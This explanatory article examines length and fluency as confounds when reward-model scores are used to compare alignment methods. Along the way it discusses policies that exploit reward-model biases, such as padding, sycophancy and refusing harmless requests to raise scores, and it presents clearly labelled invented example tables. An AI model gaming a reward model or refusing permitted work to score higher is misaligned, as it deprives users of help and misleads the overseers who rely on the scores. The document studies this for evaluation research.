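# Length and fluency as confounds in reward-model evaluation of language models

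## What do reward scores, perplexity and length measure, and why are they reported together?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually apply an alignment method, which trains the model further or steers it while it writes, to make its answers more helpful, less harmful or better suited to some task. To compare two alignment methods, researchers commonly test both on the same prompts and report three averages: the score a reward model gives the answers, as a stand-in for human judgement; the answers' perplexity, as a stand-in for fluency; and their length.

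The reward score is the main result. Perplexity and length are reported with it as checks, because automatic scores have been misleading before. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe an earlier generation of learned metrics that agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Later work found those metrics "heavily confounded by spurious correlations such as perplexity and length". A metric can therefore rank systems fairly well partly because of how long and how predictable their text is.

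### From preferences to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses yield 36). They then took a six-billion-parameter language model, removed its next-token prediction layer, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

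The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the labelers' choices. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

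If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that the labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the model by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ over all pairs, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

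The choices are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. A reward score estimates what a particular group of people tends to prefer, including any preference for longer responses.

### Scores without a zero or a common unit

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every response to another changes none of the predicted preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, explain that such a shift does not affect the pairwise loss, the ranking of responses to the same prompt, or the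 choice of the best response among several.

So a score of 1.6 has no meaning in isolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Developers pick a zero by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted all scores by one constant so that the labelers' own demonstration answers averaged 0, but this doesn't fix the level of scores for each separate prompt. Those levels are arbitrary because labelers usually compare only responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory contains no such restriction. Comparisons across prompts would fix the levels relative to each other, but hardly anyone collects them.

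Pairwise training does not fix the level of a reward model's scores on each prompt, and in practice that level varies widely. On the validation split of HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human helpfulness ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of variation in score that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. It was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings of the same prompts. The level can still carry information, although pairwise training does not guarantee that it will. On the older HelpSteer set, where human ratings do differ by prompt, the researchers subtracted an estimate of each prompt's level from the scores and kept the top 30% of all responses. For all six reward models, these responses were less helpful than those selected using the raw scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to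 4.

For a comparison of two methods the remedy is simple, provided that both answer the same $n$ prompts:

$$\bar r_B-\bar r_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^B)-r(x_i,y_i^A)\big].$$

Any constant specific to prompt $x_i$ appears in both terms and cancels. If the two averages come from different prompts, the constants don't cancel, and the difference may reflect the prompts alone. Correlating length with reward over a whole dataset has the same problem, since prompts that call for long answers may have higher constants. A within-prompt correlation, computed among several responses to one prompt, avoids this.

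Different reward models do not share a unit for their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, but those odds are for one group of labelers and one training run. When a reward model already orders nearly all its training pairs correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by widening the score gaps, so the size of its scores depends on when training stops. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models to above 99% accuracy on their own training pairs, then divided each model's score gaps by the standard deviation of its scores to allow for "arbitrary differences in reward scale between reward models". Some reward models learn from numerical ratings instead of pairs, including three of the six in *Poolwise*. A gain of 0.6 on one reward model is therefore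 not the same size as a gain of 0.6 on another, and a raw score of 1.6 from the first does not indicate a better result than a raw score of 1.0 from the second.

### The objective behind the methods

Researchers call the language model that they train or steer the policy, written $\pi$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed model they compare it with, usually a copy of the policy from before training. Much of alignment training then aims at one quantity, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

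$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. If the policy moves too far from the reference model, the reward score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

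This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A constant added to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ alike and drops out, so the missing zero does no harm to training either. The scale does not drop out. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note, multiplying all rewards by some factor has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

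Six methods recur in the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) covers most of them at length, so this section describes each in one sentence.

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate selected example answers.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses from the policy and makes their tokens more likely when the reward beats the forecast of a second, learned network, while a clipping rule keeps each step small.
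- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the second network and compares each response with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model.
- Best-of-N leaves the model as it is, samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward score.
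- Reward-guided decoding also leaves the model as it is, but scores partial responses as they grow and continues from the best of them.

PPO and GRPO in their usual form, best-of-N and reward-guided decoding all optimize a reward model's score. If the same score is then the main evaluation result, the evaluation repeats the selection criterion, and any feature the reward model wrongly favors affects both which text is chosen and how it is graded.

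### Perplexity and mean length

For a response of $T$ tokens, perplexity under a model $p$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

A model that spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens at every step has a perplexity of 8. Lower values mean more predictable text. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) compute perplexity with a separate language model and treat it as a measure of linguistic fluency. Their results table lists it beside the reward score but has no column for length. Perplexity measures how well one model predicts the next token, which can differ from how natural the text reads to a person.

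The perplexity column in an alignment table measures how well another model, often the reference model, predicts the policy's own text. Developers also use perplexity to measure how well the policy predicts text that people wrote. By this second measure, the supervised InstructGPT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, yet further passes improved both their reward scores and their human ratings.

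Mean length is the average $\bar T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i T_i$, in tokens or words. Length can also affect the reported perplexity, depending on how researchers average it. For example, if one response has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 4, and another has 10 tokens and a perplexity of 40, the mean of the two perplexities is 22. Averaging the negative log-likelihood over all 110 tokens before taking the exponential gives 4.9, because the long response contributes 100 of those tokens. Both conventions are legitimate, but readers have to guess which one was used if a paper doesn't specify it.

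There is a deeper connection. Rearranging the definition gives $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=T\log\mathrm{PPL}$ when the reference model does the scoring. Put that into the KL divergence and, for each prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[T\cdot\log\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)\big]-H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different responses. The penalty on reward is thus built out of length times log-perplexity. Entropy usually grows with length as well, so the identity does not predict whether a given policy will turn wordy or terse. It does mean that reward, perplexity and length are not three independent readings. A method that pushes on the first will generally shift the other two.

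### Length as a confounder and as a mediator

A confounder, in the loose sense common in this literature, is something other than quality that changes the score. Textbooks on causal inference are stricter and reserve the term for a common cause of both things under study. A mediator is something through which quality affects the score. Length can be either. If a policy learns to restate the question and add an unnecessary summary, and its score rises, length has confounded the comparison. Length is a mediator if the policy instead learns to include a proof step it used to skip, because the added text makes the answer better.

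Dubois and colleagues divide a method's effect on the score into a direct part, which reflects the quality of the response, and an indirect part that acts through length, which they call an undesirable mediator. Their evidence that length matters comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model picks the better of two answers to each of 805 instructions. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. One GPT-4 model, compared against its own ordinary answers, won 22.9% of the time when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. Some of this difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can include useful information that a concise one leaves out, but the win rate does not separate that benefit from the judge's preference for longer answers.

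Lambert's example of the benign reading is Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model that wrote longer answers after PPO training and rose ten places in Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Lambert judges that the extra text was good enough to help the people voting. But preference data are not labeled to separate useful length from spurious length. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if true quality does not depend on it when the prompt and the response's other features are held fixed. They argue that preferences alone cannot fully reveal which features are spurious.

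### Three invented methods

The numbers in this table are invented. All three methods answer the same prompts, and one reward model scores them all.

| Method | Mean reward | Perplexity | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 8 | 180 |
| B | 1.6 | 7 | 310 |
| C | 1.6 | 14 | 90 |

B and C both have reward scores 0.6 higher than A's. B may have added substance that needed the extra length. Alternatively, the reward model may favour long answers, and B may exploit this by filling 130 extra tokens with stock phrases, which would also explain its slightly lower perplexity. C may have cut padding, so that each remaining word carries more information and is harder to predict. It may equally have drifted into clipped, awkward text that the reward model scores highly, or the reward model may favour short answers on these prompts regardless of content.

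Either gain could also come from a few prompts. If every response scored 0.6 higher, the Bradley-Terry model would predict a 65% win rate over A. If one response in ten scored 6 higher and the rest did not change, the mean gain would still be 0.6, but the predicted win rate would be 55%.

Perplexity also does not show which method moved furthest from the reference model. If the perplexities were computed under that model, and each response were typical of its method, the total $T\log\mathrm{PPL}$ would be about 374 for A, 603 for B and 238 for C. C has the highest perplexity per token, but its whole responses would be the most probable of the three because they are short. Converting these totals to KL divergences would require each policy's entropy, which the table omits.

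A little algebra shows how little the averages pin down. Suppose the reward is the sum of true quality $q$ and a bonus of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ negative if the reward model favours short text. Then B's gain in quality over A is $0.6-1.3\lambda$, and C's is $0.6+0.9\lambda$. Three values of $\lambda$ fit the table equally well:

| Bonus per 100 tokens ($\lambda$) | B's gain in quality over A | C's gain in quality over A |
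|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.46 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −0.67 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the two methods are equally good. In the second, B has only made responses longer, and in the third, C has only made them shorter. Larger values of $\lambda$ would make B worse than A. Adding method C did not help determine $\lambda$ because it added one unknown along with one equation, and a perplexity term would only widen the range of possible answers. More prompts would make all nine averages more precise but would not solve this problem. Estimating $\lambda$ requires varying length while keeping the content the same.

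## Why do reward models often score longer answers higher?

Preference data tend to favour longer responses slightly, and training can turn this small bias into a strong link between length and score. Researchers had already noticed that answers grew longer after alignment training, and mostly blamed the PPO algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the growth mainly to the reward models.

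The reward models started from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack consists of technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains no human judgements. A language model wrote both responses, and the rejected one came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

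As a baseline, the researchers used a length heuristic that always picks the longer response. If length were unrelated to the labels, this heuristic would be right half the time. They also sampled eight responses to each test prompt, computed the Pearson correlation between length and reward among the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. The last two rows of the table give results after they balanced the training data by length.

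| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT's labels favour longer responses the least, but its reward model's scores correlate with length the most. Both can be true because a correlation does not measure the size of the length bonus. Suppose a reward model could learn only which of two responses is longer. On WebGPT, where the longer response is preferred in 55.7% of pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest with a score gap of $\log(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23, in favour of the longer one. This bonus is small, but if nothing else affected the score, length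 and reward would still correlate almost perfectly. The correlation therefore depends on how much else the model has learned. On WebGPT it had learned little else, since its accuracy was only six points above that of the length heuristic. This explanation fits RLCD less well, because its reward model was 17 points more accurate than the heuristic and still had a correlation of 0.67.

The direction of the correlation between length and score also depends on what the labels measure. A reward model that the same researchers trained on harmlessness labels had a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3.

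### Which pairs the reward models learned from

To find out where the link came from, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes through its data. After every pass except the first, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score for each training pair, then averaged each pair's results across passes. A large positive average means the model confidently ranked the pair correctly, and a large negative average means it confidently ranked the pair incorrectly.

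Most gaps were close to zero, so the models had hardly learned most of the pairs. The researchers then sorted the pairs into groups by average gap and applied the length heuristic to each group. Its accuracy rose steadily with the gap. The preferred response was usually the longer one when the reward model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong, so in both cases the model had usually scored the longer response higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

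One explanation is that reward models develop a strong length bias when they fail to learn clearer signals from the training data. People's reasons for preferring an answer differ from pair to pair, and their choices are noisy. Length is easy to detect, and people prefer the longer answer in most pairs, so a small set of easy examples can shape the scores.

If that is right, giving the model something else that is easy to learn should weaken the link, and it did. The researchers enlarged the training data by a quarter with artificial pairs, in which a response that labelers had rejected was marked as better than a response to some other prompt. These pairs train the model to reward answers that fit the question. The correlations fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The test isn't quite clean, because rejected responses tend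 to be shorter, so the artificial pairs probably also slightly favored short text.

Removing the easy examples worked less well. When the researchers kept only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the total, the correlation with length fell to 0.31 on Stack but stayed at 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy dropped on all three. Model size was not the main obstacle either, since a 13-billion-parameter version was only marginally more accurate.

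### Why balancing the data helped in two cases and not in the third

The obvious remedy is to balance the preference labels by length. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by length difference, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one at each size of difference. Always choosing the longer response then matches the labels about half the time.

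On Stack this worked roughly as intended. The correlation with length vanished and the reward model still predicted 61.9% of the labels, so it had learned something unrelated to length. On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, which is close to chance. Having less data may explain some of that drop, but the result suggests that this reward model could learn little from these labels besides length.

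On RLCD, balancing the data by length reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.67 to 0.62. The researchers suggest that easy, length-biased examples can dominate even a balanced dataset. Balancing equalises the number of pairs in which the longer and the shorter response wins, but the model may still learn more from the pairs in which the longer one wins.

Length could also correlate with reward in new samples even if the reward model did not reward length itself. RLCD's labels separate normal answers from answers that a model wrote under instructions to be unhelpful. A reward model could learn from these labels to detect real attempts to help, and longer responses may contain more of the features it detects. The balancing experiment does not distinguish this explanation from a learned preference for length itself.

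Features overlap in this way inside reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Beigi and others on length and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Responses that exploited a reward model's bias toward length had almost the same internal representations in the model as responses that exploited its bias toward sycophancy. Training a policy to exploit either bias increased both length and sycophancy.

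A gentler way to balance the data is to keep every pair but change how much each one counts in training. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that computes a training weight for each pair. To test how much of the method's effect length could explain, the researchers retrained a reward model with weights based on length alone, giving less weight to pairs whose preferred response was longer and more to pairs whose rejected response was longer. This raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a public test for reward models.

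### A shortcut that ordinary accuracy tests miss

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same link in a reward model trained on Anthropic's public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored 4,000 outputs of a supervised fine-tuned model and found that, across the pooled outputs, reward rose with length. They explained that a developer might not notice because test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and share the same bias toward length, so a model that relies on length can do well on them. The problem appears later, when a policy starts to produce text unlike the data. As a remedy, they trained the reward model together with a much smaller model, whose input they corrupted with noise so that it would learn little besides length. They then discarded the smaller model.

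One simple check is to split the test set by whether the preferred response is longer than the other. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* for reward models trained on part of the same Anthropic data. The preferred response was longer in 58% of the test pairs.

| Reward model built on | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
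|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

When the shorter response was the better one, the Gemma-based model did worse than chance. The gaps between the last two columns, 24 and 33 points, are large given that the tilt toward longer responses is only 58 to 42. Some gap is reasonable, because any predictor that makes sensible use of a weak cue will be right more often when the cue is right. Zhao and colleagues also retrained the Qwen-based model with a penalty for tracking length. It then scored 73.6% and 65.7% on the two kinds of pair, and its overall accuracy fell by less than half a point, so relying on length had added very little accuracy.

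In the same study, researchers trained a small network to predict reward from length alone, without fixing the shape of the curve, whereas most earlier corrections had assumed that each extra token adds the same amount to the score. The predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. If this holds more widely, a fixed penalty per token corrects too little for short answers and too much for long ones. However, the curve pools responses to different prompts, so part of its shape may come from the prompts.

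### Why the newer correlations cannot be ranked

Several recent papers report a single correlation between length and score for more modern reward models. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which builds a training set from difficult prompts, reports a correlation of 0.31. This figure is pooled over 5,000 of those prompts, each with five responses averaging about 1,300 tokens. Within prompts, the chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the reward model picked the longest of the five 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor, which seems fair, but it still appears to matter, and at lengths far beyond the point where the curve in the Anthropic data went flat.

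Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, mention in passing a correlation of 0.34 between length and reward. Their study is about reward models that learn to favour harmful advice, and they use the figure to show that sensitivity to length existed before their own training began. It is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. They say only that they computed it "on preference pairs", so it could be pooled over all responses, or it could relate the difference in length within each pair to the difference in score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overall Spearman correlations on RewardBench 2, a public test set, of 0.37 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork, whose developers had tried to remove length bias.

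| Study | Correlation | Kind | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | 0.55 to 0.72 | Pearson, within-prompt | Eight samples per prompt |
| Yin and colleagues | 0.31 | Pooled | Five responses to each of 5,000 prompts |
| *One Bias After Another* | 0.27 and 0.37 | Spearman, overall | RewardBench 2 |
| Puri and Prakash | 0.34 | Spearman, method not given | Preference pairs |

Pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ by almost any amount, so the drop in this table from about 0.7 in 2023 to about 0.3 now is not evidence of progress. Suppose three answers to a yes-or-no question have 20, 40 and 60 tokens and score 3, 4 and 5. Three answers to an essay question have 420, 440 and 460 tokens, and their scores also rise by one point for every 20 tokens. The within-prompt correlation is exactly 1 for both questions. The pooled correlation is 0.08 if the essay answers also score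 3, 4 and 5, almost 1 if they all score ten points higher, and −0.97 if they all score ten points lower. Pairwise training leaves the level of each prompt's scores arbitrary, so all three cases describe the same preferences.

Within-prompt correlations between length and score can also be hard to compare. If the sampled responses are all about equally long, length can explain little of the variation in their scores. If they differ greatly in quality, quality explains more of the variation and the correlation falls, even when the bonus per token is the same. A fair ranking of reward models would require every model to score the same responses to the same prompts.

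### How much of the preference for length is deserved

None of these correlations holds content fixed, so none strictly measures length bias. People often want detail, which takes more words. Zhao and colleagues concede about their own method that raters tend to prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for long answers. The right correlation between length and reward is therefore probably not zero. Lamparth and colleagues likewise say that part of the correlation reflects real informativeness and that corrections should not remove that part.

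Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of length, such as being correct, consistent and free of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. It generally grows with length, and they estimate it using conditional entropy. They assume that perceived quality depends on the sum of the two. On this view, length raises a win rate mainly because longer answers contain more information.

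Hu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, which both wrote the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate is a tie. To vary desirability, they kept information mass roughly constant and changed the instructions. Answers written to be biased, illogical, self-contradictory or toxic lost by wide margins, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. In the most direct test of length, they pasted the same answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information. These answers won less than half the time. To vary information mass, they asked only for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

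The experiments rule out the simplest theory, that a GPT-4 judge just rewards more tokens. They are weaker evidence about subtle padding, because text that repeats itself three times is easy to spot, while the padding that worries developers is fluent and looks relevant. The decomposition is also an assumption. The results are compatible with it, but other formulas would fit them as well.

Those tests used a language model as judge. Hu and colleagues tested reward models more narrowly, giving ten widely used ones only the concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten scored detailed answers highest and concise answers lowest, and for nine of them the score rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence of length bias, but their human raters ranked the answers in the same order. Against ordinary answers, concise ones won 10.8%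 of the time and detailed ones won 61.6%. A reward model that had learned human preferences perfectly would produce the same ranking. To show bias, they would have had to test the reward models on the tripled and padded answers too.

Both people and language models tend to prefer longer answers when they label data. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, found that language-model judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. Human evaluators chose it slightly more often. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer once the difference was large enough, though the pattern varied from question to question. The longer answers may really have been better, as that paper notes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) comes closer to separating length from quality, for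 medical questions. The winning responses were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with ratings of accuracy and safety.

Token count is a rough measure of verbosity, because the right length depends on the question. The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) define verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for. Under that definition, two responses of the same length can get opposite ratings, and a bare "yes" is succinct only when the question needs no more.

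Experiments that deliberately vary length are more informative, and two of them tested people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read a model's answers with explanations of three different lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If confidence feeds into preference labels, reward models could learn to score longer answers higher even when they are no more useful. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) asked people to judge whether a system's answers were correct. Longer explanations helped them more than concise ones when shown on a screen, but made them less accurate when read aloud. In both experiments, the longer explanations also contained more information, and neither experiment asked people which answer they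 preferred.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a cleaner test for language-model judges that would work equally well for human labelers or reward models. It uses 50 pairs in which the longer response only adds filler to the shorter one, and 25 in which the shorter response is a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that responds only to length picks the longer text in both sets, while one that responds to quality prefers the complete answers to the cut ones but has no preference for added filler.

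## When does a higher reward come with a shorter answer?

In the invented comparison of three methods, method C scored higher than method A with half as many tokens. A real policy could achieve this by cutting padding, but also by refusing more requests, dropping caveats and objections, or skipping reasoning it needed.

### Refusing more often

In Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness reward model, reward and length had a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3. They suggest this is because short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The model also predicted only 68% of held-out labels correctly, so it failed to capture much of what the labelers cared about.

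PPO made responses longer with all three helpfulness reward models but not with the harmlessness model, though the researchers don't report that responses became shorter in that case. The outputs there eventually began to look strange, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit some shallow feature other than length.

Suppose a reward model gives every refusal a score of 2 and every answer a score of 1, and that refusals have 20 tokens and answers have 150. Refusing more often then raises the average reward and lowers the average length.

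| | Refusals | Answers | Mean reward | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% | 1.3 | 111 |
| After training | 70% | 30% | 1.7 | 59 |

The policy's average reward rose by 0.4 points and its average response became 52 tokens shorter, but its answers are no better than before. Both changes come entirely from a shift in the proportion of refusals to answers. A different policy could reach the same two averages by still refusing 30% of requests and writing better answers that average 76 tokens and score 1.57.

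Whether the extra refusals are an improvement depends on the prompts. Suppose the policy refused 30 of every 100 prompts before training and now refuses those and 40 more. If only the original 30 are harmful, the policy now refuses 40 harmless requests and is much less useful. If 70 are harmful, it could have stopped answering 40 dangerous requests. Evaluators should therefore report the refusal rate separately for harmful and harmless prompts. They should also check the quality of the remaining answers on prompts that the policy answered both before and after training. Otherwise the answers may seem to improve just because the policy now refuses the harder questions.

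A reward model can favour longer answers even when length and score are negatively correlated. In an invented example, three of six responses to a prompt are 20-token refusals that each score 2. The other three are answers of 100, 150 and 200 tokens, which score 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score is −0.59 over all six responses but exactly 1 among the answers. Training on these scores would reward a policy for refusing more often and for writing more when it did answer. The two effects could cancel in the mean length, and a reader who saw only that number would miss both.

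### Reward models trained against verbosity

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for long responses, mostly by curating the training data. *One Bias After Another* tested whether these efforts had overcorrected. It used GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is correct.

They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, checked the answers, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, with more explanation and context but the same final answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words. They then measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect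 one, first using the original correct solution and then its verbose version.

An unbiased reward model would do equally well on both versions, but none of the five did. The last column of the table gives the Spearman correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Change (points) | Correlation on RewardBench 2 |
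|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |

The DeBERTa model is the oldest of the five and shows the familiar bias toward longer answers. When the solutions were about equally long, it could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the correct solutions were verbose, its accuracy rose to 83.7%, the highest of the five. A test set whose correct answers happened to be longer would therefore rank the worst of these models first.

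The four newer models erred in the other direction. On at least a quarter of the problems, the AllenAI model ranked the concise correct solution above the incorrect one but ranked the verbose correct solution below it. A policy trained on such scores could gain more reward from shortening its answers than from correcting them. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct final answer adds 1 point and every 100 words subtracts 0.4. A correct solution 300 words longer than an incorrect one would then score 0.2 points lower.

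Some penalty for verbosity is reasonable, since few people want 477 words on a school maths problem. The researchers accept this and ask only that verbosity alone not make an incorrect answer score higher than a correct one. A weakness of the test is that the rewriting may have changed more than length. A small model told to add context can introduce mistakes or confusing passages, and a reward model should score those lower.

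The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. The researchers attribute it to the curated training data. Lamparth and colleagues agree and call the result overcorrection, but they add that a shift toward some other, unmeasured feature could also explain the numbers. The five models differ in size, base model and training data, so a firmer test would train the same reward model with and without the curation.

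The correlations in the last column of the table are weak evidence of how a model treats verbose solutions. All five are positive, including those of the four models that penalised verbose solutions. Among these four, the AllenAI model had the largest penalty and the second-highest correlation. The correlations are pooled over prompts, so differences between prompts may account for part of them. Also, on a broad set of prompts, a longer response often contains more useful material, whereas the verbose maths solutions mostly explained the same steps at greater length. A reward model can therefore favour longer responses across the broad set and still penalise verbose maths solutions. A developer who saw only the AllenAI model's correlation of 0.37 might conclude that it still favoured long text, and add a length penalty that made its bias against verbose solutions worse.

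The problem may not show up in ordinary samples from a policy either. In another experiment, the researchers drew 64 responses per prompt and computed the within-prompt correlation between length and reward for all five models. The absolute correlations averaged 0.10 on AlpacaEval instructions and 0.08 on maths problems. Responses sampled from one policy probably differ much less in length than a 171-word solution and its 477-word rewrite. The penalty could matter more during training, when the policy may move well away from its usual length.

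The best way to judge shorter responses is to use questions with checkable answers. If a policy writes less but solves as many problems, it has probably cut padding. If its accuracy falls while its reward rises, the reward model is rewarding brevity at the expense of correctness. It also helps to compare the rewards for concise correct, verbose correct and incorrect solutions. A reward model may reasonably prefer the concise correct solution, as long as it ranks both correct ones above the incorrect one.

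### Agreement and confidence

Shorter answers can score higher even if the reward model ignores length, as long as it rewards something that takes fewer words. Agreeing with the user may be one example.

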